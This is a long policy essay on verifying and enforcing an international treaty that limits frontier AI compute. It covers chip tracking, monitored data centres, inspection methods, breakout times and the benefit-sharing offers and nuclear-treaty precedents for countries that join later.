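New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could register each chip when it is made and track it through packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. MIRI's draft agreement requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips and a halt to production at any plant that inspectors can't monitor.

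The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. For 13 years, it let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles. Chip inspectors would have to go inside the factories, because weighing a lorry doesn't show what the chips in it can do. China would have to admit them to the factories that supply Huawei, or a growing share of the world's chips would go uncounted.

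Timing a chip's replies to signals could also help to verify its location. Servers at known places send the chip a signal and measure how long it takes to reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives after *t* seconds is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this technique as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. The technique depends on a secret key inside the chip, and current chips may not protect that key well enough against a state.

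*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that export controls offer a chance to test these tools before any treaty exists. If the tools worked, the founders would also have less to search for later. Once every new chip enters a monitored site, the stock of hidden chips can't grow, so inspectors need to search for old chips only when a country joins.

### Bringing large clusters into monitored sites

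Under MIRI's draft, members would have 120 days to put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a bigger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Inspectors would then count the chips and install cameras and seals so that no one could remove any chips unnoticed. The IAEA does similar work at more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but warns that visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. For the largest sites, the founders could copy the American nuclear regulator, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant.

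If a member suspects an undeclared site, it can request a challenge inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of approval. The draft allows 20 of these inspections a year in each country, which is few compared with the number of possible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw at least 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100 chips. Members would need good intelligence to narrow the list before requesting inspections.

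A more serious fault in the draft is that a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. The founders should copy that rule, though it may not be enough, because no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

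### Telling training from ordinary use

The same chips can train a model or run it for users, so inspectors need to know which they are being used for. One approach is to make training impractical by limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Training requires chips to exchange large amounts of data constantly, whereas a model that answers in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Operators could build this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code.

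Inspectors can also check the operator's log of jobs by re-running a random sample and comparing the results. If a fraction *f* of the logged chip time is false and inspectors re-run *n* equal blocks of it, their chance of hitting at least one false block is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Suppose each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then occupy 10,000 chips for 28 hours, or 1.3% of the site's chip time over three months, and inspectors would need about 230 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. With 100,000 chips, the run would take under three hours and inspectors would need about 2,300 checks. Low thresholds are therefore hardest to check at the biggest sites, even when inspectors can see every chip.

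The calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record and that both sides trust the computer doing the re-run. No computer that both sides trust exists yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to reduce the need for one by recording the traffic on the link between a whole data centre and the outside world.

A third possibility is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which would check the chip's work and destroy its own secrets if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later Scher and colleagues expected on-chip controls that could withstand attacks by a state to take two to five more years. Until such tools work, MIRI's draft would require owners to switch off any group of chips if inspectors can't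 establish what it is doing.

### Checking research limits

Interviews and informants matter most when a regime limits research as well as compute, because inspectors can't count ideas. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them might come up with a useful idea.

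Chip monitoring also helps with limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that monitoring can't rule out work on new algorithms at a small secret site, but it can stop people from using those algorithms on the largest clusters. Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors would also read the code for medium-sized training runs. An unfamiliar technique in that code would be evidence that someone had been doing forbidden research.

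Interviews are weaker evidence. MIRI's draft lets a researcher's own government supervise interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but few people would accuse their government in front of one of its officials. In early 2003, many Iraqi scientists would talk to UN inspectors only with a witness or a tape recorder present. Iraq had no active weapons programme at the time, so a scientist's fear of speaking alone doesn't prove a violation.

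Whistleblowers may reveal more, particularly if the people inside a secret project are afraid of what they are building. The draft protects their identity, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them and offers their families asylum. Whistleblowers would still take a great risk. Israeli agents abducted Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, and he spent 18 years in prison.

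### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites comes from calculating how long a run would take. If *N* chips each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of *C* operations takes *C*/(*N* × 10¹⁵) seconds. Sixteen chips would take 625,000 seconds, or about a week, to do 10²² FLOP, and about two years to do 10²⁴.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | When MIRI would register such clusters |
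|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 116 days | 320 years | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 116 days | Day 1 |

The cap does little to enforce MIRI's lower threshold. Anyone with 16 chips could cross 10²² FLOP in a week without the required approval, and inspectors would probably not notice. The cap does make a banned run impractical, because the owner would have to run the chips for two years without being reported. That time shrinks as algorithms improve. At MIRI's rate of threefold improvement a year, the two-year run would take eight months after one year, 80 days after two and 27 days after three.

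The registration dates in the last column come from an appendix to MIRI's draft. Each size of cluster would come under monitoring at about the time it could first reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty text is stricter and gives members 120 days for clusters of every size. The appendix is probably more realistic, because small clusters are hard to find.

The table also shows that a lower threshold is harder to enforce. A hidden site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, could break MIRI's ban in little more than a day. It would need over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the level at which Intelsat for AGI requires a permit. Inspectors could therefore enforce the higher threshold mostly by finding large buildings, but to enforce the lower one they would also have to find clusters of a few dozen or a few hundred chips, with little help from satellites.

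Breakout time is the time a state needs to reach a forbidden capability once it stops complying. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips, it could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within hours. That alone would not be a catastrophe, since dozens of models had passed this level by 2025. The most important breakout time is the one for superintelligence, which nobody can calculate because nobody knows how much compute it would take. But a state that still had its chips would already have most of what it needed to break out.

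Scher and colleagues at MIRI considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose the use of existing AI. Keeping the chips leaves less warning if a country breaks the rules, and they rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to make up for that. But their procedure may be too slow. It gives a suspected member five days to explain itself and another day to admit inspectors, and in those six days a site with 10,000 chips could finish five training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Large sites therefore need inspectors or automatic controls that can cut the power at once.

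### Why each side wants its own evidence

A government that believes a violation could destroy it will not rely entirely on a shared inspectorate that its rival might block, deceive or infiltrate. MIRI's draft therefore also allows for intelligence gathering by the United States and China. Like several nuclear treaties, it forbids members to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensors.

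National intelligence can be wrong, though, or other governments may suspect that it is. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The American government trusted its own assessment instead and invaded, but the inspectors were right. Even when a country's own evidence satisfies its leaders, they need shared evidence to persuade everyone else.

Each side will also suspect verification tools that the other has built. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers recommend developing the tools in ways that both countries can trust. They distinguish verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and find that some methods are more mature than others. A third country could also help develop or run the checks, and the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes Australia.

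### Inspection and secrecy

An inspector who can establish what a data centre is doing may also learn things its owner has good reason to protect, including model weights, training methods, customers' conversations and military work. Owners can reasonably fear that inspections will be used for spying. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, and the UN replaced the team later that year.

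To limit what inspectors can take away, MIRI's draft would have them read code and data under supervision, with a log of everything they opened, and would bar them from removing storage devices. Sensitive sites could have more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors. This concession may be unavoidable, since no military would open all its computers to a rival. But a government would most plausibly put a secret AI project at a military site, so the concession would reduce inspectors' access to the sites they had most reason to suspect.

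Technical tools could ease the conflict between checking compliance and keeping work confidential. A bandwidth limit reveals nothing about the work it permits, and some proposed methods would prove that a computing job followed the rules without revealing its contents. This confidentiality is the main reason to pay for new tools when inspection visits already work.

Other countries have a separate reason to worry, because the draft requires the shared inspectorate to pass everything it learns to the United States and China. A German or Indian company that declared a training run would in effect be showing its methods to the governments of its two strongest competitors. This will be a strong reason not to join unless the founders change the rule, which they could easily do, for example by having the inspectorate send the two governments only its findings about compliance.

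### The power that monitoring gives governments

Tracking chips, training runs and researchers also gives governments new ways to control people. Scher and colleagues reply, as they do to the same worry about research limits, that an obedient superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control could reduce abuse.

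The comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. Someone who doubts that will think the treaty would certainly reduce liberty now to prevent a later loss that is only speculative. The proposed safeguards would also be weakest where people most need them. For example, a Chinese researcher on a list of people with dangerous skills could not expect an independent court to remove their name.

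The objection applies much more to monitoring people than to monitoring chips. Cameras in a data centre reveal little about anyone's private life, and very few individuals own 16 H100s. A regime that limits only compute could work without interviews or lists of researchers. This is a reason to prefer a permit system like Intelsat for AGI to MIRI's halt, if both are adequate against the danger.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

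People inside the AI companies have asked for tools of this kind. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatories (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

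The signatories fear that AI research done by AI could advance faster than people can understand or control the results. In the text that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they argue that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. Having those means is also in the companies' interest, because a company loses less from a slowdown if it can be sure that its competitors are slowing down too. The statement asks only for the ability to slow down and sets no limit. *How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project published a week later, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability.

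OpenAI backed the request and hopes to contribute to work led by the American government. The most visible response from governments since then has been another appeal, made in September, when leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The White House accord of the same month relies on company audits, which would not show the Chinese government what an American data centre was doing.

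The field is still tiny for a task of this size. Shortly after the letter, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers doing the work. In an earlier appeal for recruits, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya complained of too little talent, money and coordination. Progress may therefore depend more on whether a government decides to fund the work than on how difficult the engineering is.

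### If large training runs matter less

Every step so far depends on dangerous AI needing many chips. If better algorithms or new methods reduce that need, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. The other steps would keep working for longer, because inspectors can track and monitor each known chip even if a violation requires only a few. But a hidden cluster would become more dangerous as algorithms improve, even if its owner added no chips. This is a reason to count the world's chips soon, even before the founders agree on a limit.

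Checking is harder if AI makes rapid progress through use after training. Inspectors would then have to distinguish a model improving AI from one writing ordinary software, though both may involve similar code on the same chips. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that checks on use would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored nearly all the relevant clusters. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring could eventually become impossible if AI keeps improving before an agreement begins.

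Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one secure data centre and monitoring that building closely. Developers of closed models could do this, but it would not work for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download.

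## Deciding what to offer countries that join later

A country that joins an existing control regime opens its data centres to inspectors and gives up the chance to build the most capable AI itself. In return, the founders can offer anything from AI-designed medicines to a copy of their best model. They will prefer benefits they can take back if the country cheats. But they could also take those benefits back from a country that had kept every promise, so joining countries can usually rely least on the benefits that are safest for the founders to offer.

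### What the founders can share

| Offer | What a recipient could do with it | Whether the founders can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Products of advanced AI, such as medicines | Use them, with little help towards building AI | They can stop new supplies but can't take back a formula |
| Restricted access to models on the founders' servers | Use AI for most work, and train a weaker imitation on the answers | Yes, within minutes |
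| Profits or equity | Spend the money on anything, including its own AI | They can stop future payments only |
| Chips | Train and run its own models | They can stop new shipments; chips already delivered keep working unless they need regular permission to run |
| A vote | Help to loosen the rules for everyone | Only if the treaty allows suspension |
| Model weights | Run the model, copy it and remove its safeguards | No |

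The order is approximate. Money is harmless until someone sells the recipient chips, and a single vote matters only when the count is close.

Server access suits the founders best because the model stays on their machines, where the operator can record requests, refuse dangerous ones and close an account at once. This control also creates a risk for the recipient, because if its hospitals and tax offices run on a foreign model, whoever controls the account can stop them from working.

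Belfield suggests that chips could be made easier to withdraw if they stopped working without regular permission from the supplier. If the founders only half trusted a country, they could also limit the connections between its chips, so that it could run models but would struggle to train frontier ones. Neither feature is yet secure enough to withstand a determined state's attempts to bypass it.

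Model weights are the hardest thing to share safely. Belfield suggests that a joint project could send them to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country, which would adapt the model for local use. He compares this to an enrichment plant shipping reactor fuel to power stations under IAEA supervision. The comparison fails in one important respect, because inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it. An inventory check would not reveal that a company had secretly copied a model, since the company would still have the original.

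### Three detailed offers

Under Forethought's plan for an Intelsat for AGI, a non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission, and has not carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Taken literally, the second condition would exclude China from the start, since the American government has blamed Chinese state hackers for many attacks on its networks. For China to be in good standing, the treaty would have to count only attacks made after it takes effect.

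A non-member country in good standing would receive a fraction of the project's profits and could trade in products developed by AI. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and to give it a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the draft treaty does not define. The country could also buy access, through a server, to the models that the project chooses to open. Forethought's summary describes this access as cheap, but the draft sets no price. Only members could buy frontier chips, so non-members would depend on the project's servers for the best AI, and the founders could vote to end a country's good standing.

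The profits would come from the 10% of equity reserved for these countries, half divided equally among them and half by population. Suppose the project paid out $1 trillion a year and every country except the nine founders was in good standing, about 180 countries with 7.4 billion people. Each country would receive $278 million a year, plus $6.76 for each inhabitant.

| Country | Population | Yearly payment | Per person |
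|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.45 billion | $10.1 billion | $7 |
| Brazil | 212 million | $1.7 billion | $8 |
| Kenya | 56 million | $660 million | $12 |
| Iceland | 390,000 | $281 million | $720 |
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | $278 million | $28,000 |

The $100 billion total is about half of what rich countries gave in official aid in 2024, so the offer is generous by that standard. But it gives the most per person to tiny states that could never build frontier AI, and the least to a country like India that might. Dividing all the reserved equity by population would raise India's payment to only about $14 a person. The United States would receive about $1,500 a person, although it would have paid for its shares. Access and trade would therefore have to be the main attraction for large countries.

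Belfield proposes two institutions, one of which is an International AI Agency that would write safety standards for frontier AI, check that countries follow them, and promote research and access. He models this dual role on the IAEA, whose statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and prevent its military use. The agency could help poorer countries train specialists and acquire computing infrastructure, and it would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes.

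The Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency by restricting exports. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import state-of-the-art chips in large quantities, though a country that later complied would regain access. Belfield would start with a registry of chips, which at first would need reports only from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Supplier audits and controls built into the chips would follow, and exports would depend on compliance with the agency only in the last phase.

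A regulated country could therefore train its own frontier models, which Forethought's plan allows only with the project's permission. That makes the offer more attractive but also riskier, because a country that leaves would still have the chips it had imported. Belfield concedes that critics could call the arrangement arrogant, as they do the nuclear one, and that big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. His scheme also has no budget for sharing benefits. He mentions a French proposal for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, but at 2025 prices that would buy fewer than 20,000 H100 chips, even with nothing spent on buildings or electricity.

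*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes that members make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits widely, and to work together to keep dangerous systems from non-members. The shared benefits would compensate countries for what they lose by regulating. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states willing to accept all three commitments could join.

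O'Keefe would let recipients take the lead in choosing their benefits. One country might choose subsidised access or help in adapting models to its needs, while another might prefer reserved computing capacity, training for its specialists, or cash. This is an advantage over a fixed formula, because a government knows better than the founders what would justify to its voters the freedom it gives up. O'Keefe also recognises that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips or weights it had received. He wants benefits that are useful to recipients and still safe if they defect, but leaves open how to design them.

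### The nuclear bargain

O'Keefe's title refers to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium and other bomb material to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, farming and medicine. Governments founded the agency, the IAEA, in 1957, but it never became a large bank of nuclear fuel. The United States and other suppliers mostly made their own deals with individual countries, while the IAEA gave technical help and carried out inspections.

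The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned these arrangements into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In exchange, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed suppliers to help. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Each member also gained some assurance that its neighbours were not building a bomb, which many governments probably valued more than help with peaceful nuclear technology.

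Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has had about 190 parties, and Belfield counts 178 members of the IAEA. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons, though Israel does not admit it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty. So the bargain attracted the many countries that had little wish for a bomb but did not stop several that wanted one badly. South Africa was an exception, as it dismantled six weapons before it joined in 1991.

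A supplier can lose control of equipment once it hands it over, as Canada did in India. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked, because the IAEA did not exist yet. Indian engineers took plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The government called the explosion peaceful and denied breaking its promise. Canada stopped its nuclear aid, but India already had the reactor and ran it until 2010.

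India's 1974 nuclear test led the main exporters to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tighten their terms. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspections. This gave India one of the main benefits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it kept its weapons. Other governments could conclude that a large enough country can refuse the treaty's terms and still receive its benefits later.

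Suppliers did better when the recipient still needed something from them. In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. The United States threatened to block financing for a power reactor and hinted that military support was also at risk, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. South Korea relied on American troops for its defence, which gave the United States leverage that few AI suppliers will have.

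A founding group could let countries that join later use a model on its servers, and could cut off that access if necessary. Canada could not do this in 1974, because the reactor it had supplied was in India. Belfield prefers server access to sharing the weights for security reasons. Losing access would also hurt a country more than losing a research reactor, since its whole economy may come to use the model. A country that received the weights would be harder to stop than India was, because it would not need years of engineering to turn them into something dangerous and could easily pass copies to others.

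Promises to share may also fall short if their funding is voluntary. IAEA members have to pay for inspections through their regular contributions, but most of the money for technical aid is voluntary. O'Keefe notes that some people in poorer countries feel such programmes have fallen short of their aims. An AI treaty could avoid this by funding both inspections and aid from the same compulsory contributions.

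### The American attempt to attach conditions

The nearest thing to such an offer for AI was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule grew out of a long negotiation with one buyer, the Emirati company G42, which had to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and accept Microsoft as a partner before it could get Nvidia chips. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains that American officials wanted standard terms because bargaining with every country separately took too long.

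| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eighteen close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Almost no restrictions |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India and many NATO members | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or twice that after an agreement with the United States |
| 3 | Adversaries, including China | Effectively barred, as before |

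A company in a second-tier country could get chips beyond that country's limit if it met security standards and gave assurances against uses that violate human rights, such as mass surveillance. American cloud companies could build data centres in most countries under one general permission. They had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, and could put no more than a quarter outside the first tier and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful proprietary models, though no model at the time was above the threshold.

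The conditions protected chips and weights from theft and misuse. They did not limit the capability of AI systems that a buyer could build with its permitted chips, so the framework was only part of a control regime. But it established the mechanism that Belfield and O'Keefe need, in which better access depends on accepting the supplier's rules.

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule and warned that buyers would turn to China. The Carnegie Endowment thought the criticism partly self-serving and pointed out that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips. The tiers also offended friendly governments. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that export controls should constrain adversaries rather than allies, and cited the Baltic states among the allies the rule affected. When founders rank countries, they show publicly whom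 they trust. They might avoid this by publishing the conditions for each level of access and letting any country that meets them qualify.

The government never put the rule into practice. A week before it was due to take effect on 15 May, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to replace it with something simpler, and that month the government announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it only in November 2026. This regulation also introduced new licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials fear that dealers will divert them. It also requires a licence to supply overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, which closes much of a gap that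 Chinese laboratories had used.

Meanwhile, the US government turned to promoting AI exports. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that companies had sent 78 applications to the government's AI export programme by July 2026, three times as many as officials expected. In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups of companies, each with a package that runs from hardware to software applications. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that American diplomats will offer foreign governments a "menu" of these packages, and that the sellers get faster export reviews and priority for federal financing. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for single deals without offering a full package.

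The America First Policy Institute, in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, expects American standards for using and developing AI to spread along with the products. If so, promoting exports would spread some of a regime's rules without a treaty, though not a limit on what buyers may train. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, criticise the American export programme and want the government to use it as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

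The largest recent deal does have conditions. On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to allow up to 300,000 advanced chips into Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the country's national AI company, and the rest are for American companies' data centres there. Qatar must protect the chips from theft and remote misuse and check who its customers are. American officials will monitor compliance.

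QAI's share equals the most that a second-tier country with an American agreement could have bought under the old rule, though newer chips are more powerful and the deal runs a year longer. The administration has thus returned, one country at a time, to terms similar to those it abandoned. The announcement includes no limit on what Qatar may train. Even if QAI's chips were only as powerful as the H100, they could pass Forethought's permit threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP in under four months.

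G42 and Qatar show that buyers will accept strict security terms when they want the chips enough. Both are rich and depend on the United States in other ways, and the conditions they agreed to barely limited their plans for AI. Poorer or prouder countries may be harder to persuade, and China's offer has improved. By December 2025 Alibaba and Huawei were marketing "AI in a box" packages of chips, cloud services and trained models to less technically advanced customers, according to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025). The think tank IFP recommends that American exporters address worries about sovereignty by offering data centres in the buyer's own country and confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from whoever runs the machines. Those data centres would also make the benefit harder to withdraw.

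American terms have changed more than the buyers have. In under two years, the government published a system of tiers with limits meant to last until the end of 2027, withdrew it four months later before it took effect, promoted exports and then added licences for five countries. It also used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models and restored access 18 days later, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Lawfare says the law swings between strictness and leniency because the controls cost the companies on which American leadership in AI depends billions of dollars in sales. If that is right, a new president won't end the swings, and a government that planned its health service around American models would have to expect another interruption.

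### Whether the founders would keep a promise to share

Countries that join later would receive most of the value of these offers after the founders had built very powerful AI, when the founders might have little reason to keep their promises. By then, a country that had accepted limits could not recover the years it had gone without developing its own AI.

Such a promise holds without outside enforcement when both sides do better by keeping to the deal. Let *F* be the yearly value to a country of the benefits it still expects, and let *c* be what it costs the founders to provide each dollar of that value. Let *G* be what the country would gain each year by breaking the rules, and *H* what the founders would lose each year if it did. The country complies if *F* is greater than *G*, and the founders keep sharing if *cF* is less than *H*, so an offer works only if *F* lies between *G* and *H*/*c*.

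Suppose *G* is $5 billion and *H* is $2 billion. Cash costs the founders its full value, so *c* is 1, and a payment would have to be both above $5 billion and below $2 billion, which is impossible. Server access costs the founders much less than it is worth to the country. If *c* is 0.1, any offer worth between $5 billion and $20 billion a year satisfies both sides. But if the founders become so strong that the country's defection would cost them only $300 million, the upper limit falls to $3 billion and no offer works. The figures are invented, but the example suggests that founders are more likely to keep promises of access than promises of money, and that even promises of access can fail once the founders have decisive power.

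The calculation leaves out goodwill. Founding countries made enormously rich by AI might share simply because they could easily afford to, but the history of aid is discouraging. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, which the United States never accepted. In 2024 the main donors gave about 0.33% on average, although they had become far richer since 1970.

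Britain's experience with the atomic bomb is a closer parallel. British scientists helped the American project during the war, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. Congress, which did not know of the agreement, made such collaboration illegal in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Belfield notes that Canada was shut out too. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, once Britain had knowledge worth trading. A country that had stopped developing AI would have no comparable way to regain cooperation.

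One possible remedy is to give countries shares before anyone has built AGI. The founders would then only have to refrain from taking property, which is easier than being generous later. Agreement should also be easier while nobody knows who would win. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) applies a similar idea to the two main rivals, proposing that both governments back a single laboratory. Shares would be safer still if they were the same kind that American investors held, because a founder that cut the dividend would also hurt its own citizens.

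The founders could still act against a single shareholder. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which shows that a claim may be worth little when the other side controls the accounts. Forethought's reserved equity is weaker than ordinary property because a country would forfeit it if it lost its good standing. The founders could partly address this by making some of the shares permanent once a country had complied for several years. They would lose some power to punish cheating, but they would have more to offer at the start.

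Treaties make promises politically harder to break, but they have protected weak countries poorly when a strong one had much to gain. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up the nuclear weapons left on its territory, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. The Intelsat plan's pledges on sovereignty would be treaty commitments of this kind. Even so, a treaty is better than a leader's private word, as Britain found. It would be stronger if each founder wrote the sharing rules into its own law before later members gave anything up, so that its courts and legislature had a stake in them.

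Staged transfer reduces the trust each side needs. The founders might supply a first data centre when a country registers its chips, more computing capacity when inspectors arrive, and a larger share of profits after each year of compliance. If either side stopped, the other would lose only one stage. The method works while both sides still have something to exchange, so the schedule should deliver as much as possible before AGI. But a country that receives its benefits early has less to lose by leaving, which is the danger O'Keefe identified. Chips that need regular permission to run would help, provided several countries gave that permission jointly and the United States could not refuse it alone.

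Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that follow its rules but lose their supply for political reasons. The founders of an AI regime could similarly set up a reserve data centre in a third country and let an international body decide who qualified for access. The data centre would need its own copy of the model weights, so the founders would have to accept a greater risk of theft to make their promise of access believable.

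## Judging whether a country gains by staying out

A government that receives the founders' offer will compare it with what it could get alone. Outside the regime, it keeps the chance of building frontier AI itself and enjoys some of the safety that other countries' restraint produces. It also faces whatever penalties the members impose, and the danger that its own project ends in disaster. It gains by joining if

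*B* − *K* > *pV* + *S* − *T* − *R*

On the left, *B* is the value of the benefits the regime shares with the country, including the safety members get, and *K* is what the country gives up by accepting the controls. On the right, *p* is the country's chance of building frontier AI on its own, and *V* is the value it would get from doing so. *S* is the safety it gets from the regime without joining, *T* is the penalty for staying out, and *R* is the expected loss from disasters its own project might cause.

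The numbers below are invented, but they show how differently two governments can see the same offer.

| | Small state | Great power |
|---|---|---|
| Shared benefits minus cost of controls | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Chance of frontier AI times its value | 1% × 100 = 1 | 40% × 100 = 40 |
| Free safety | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for staying out | 4 | 10 |
| Total outside, before disaster risk | 0 | 33 |

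The small state joins even if it thinks its own project would be perfectly safe. The great power joins only if it expects to lose more than 28 through its own project. If it would lose 1,000 in a disaster, a risk above 2.8% is enough. If the project has a 40% chance of success and can cause a disaster only if it succeeds, the great power must believe that success would bring a more than 7% chance of disaster.

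*R* doesn't include the risk a country expects from other countries' projects, because if a rival will continue whether or not the country joins, the danger is the same inside the regime and outside. To change a government's decision, the founders have to persuade it that its own engineers might cause the disaster. The exception is a rival that will stop only if this country stops too. If that rival's project carries a 2% risk of the same disaster, joining is worth another 20, so the great power needs to expect a loss of only 8 from its own project. This is a good reason to bring the two strongest rivals in together.

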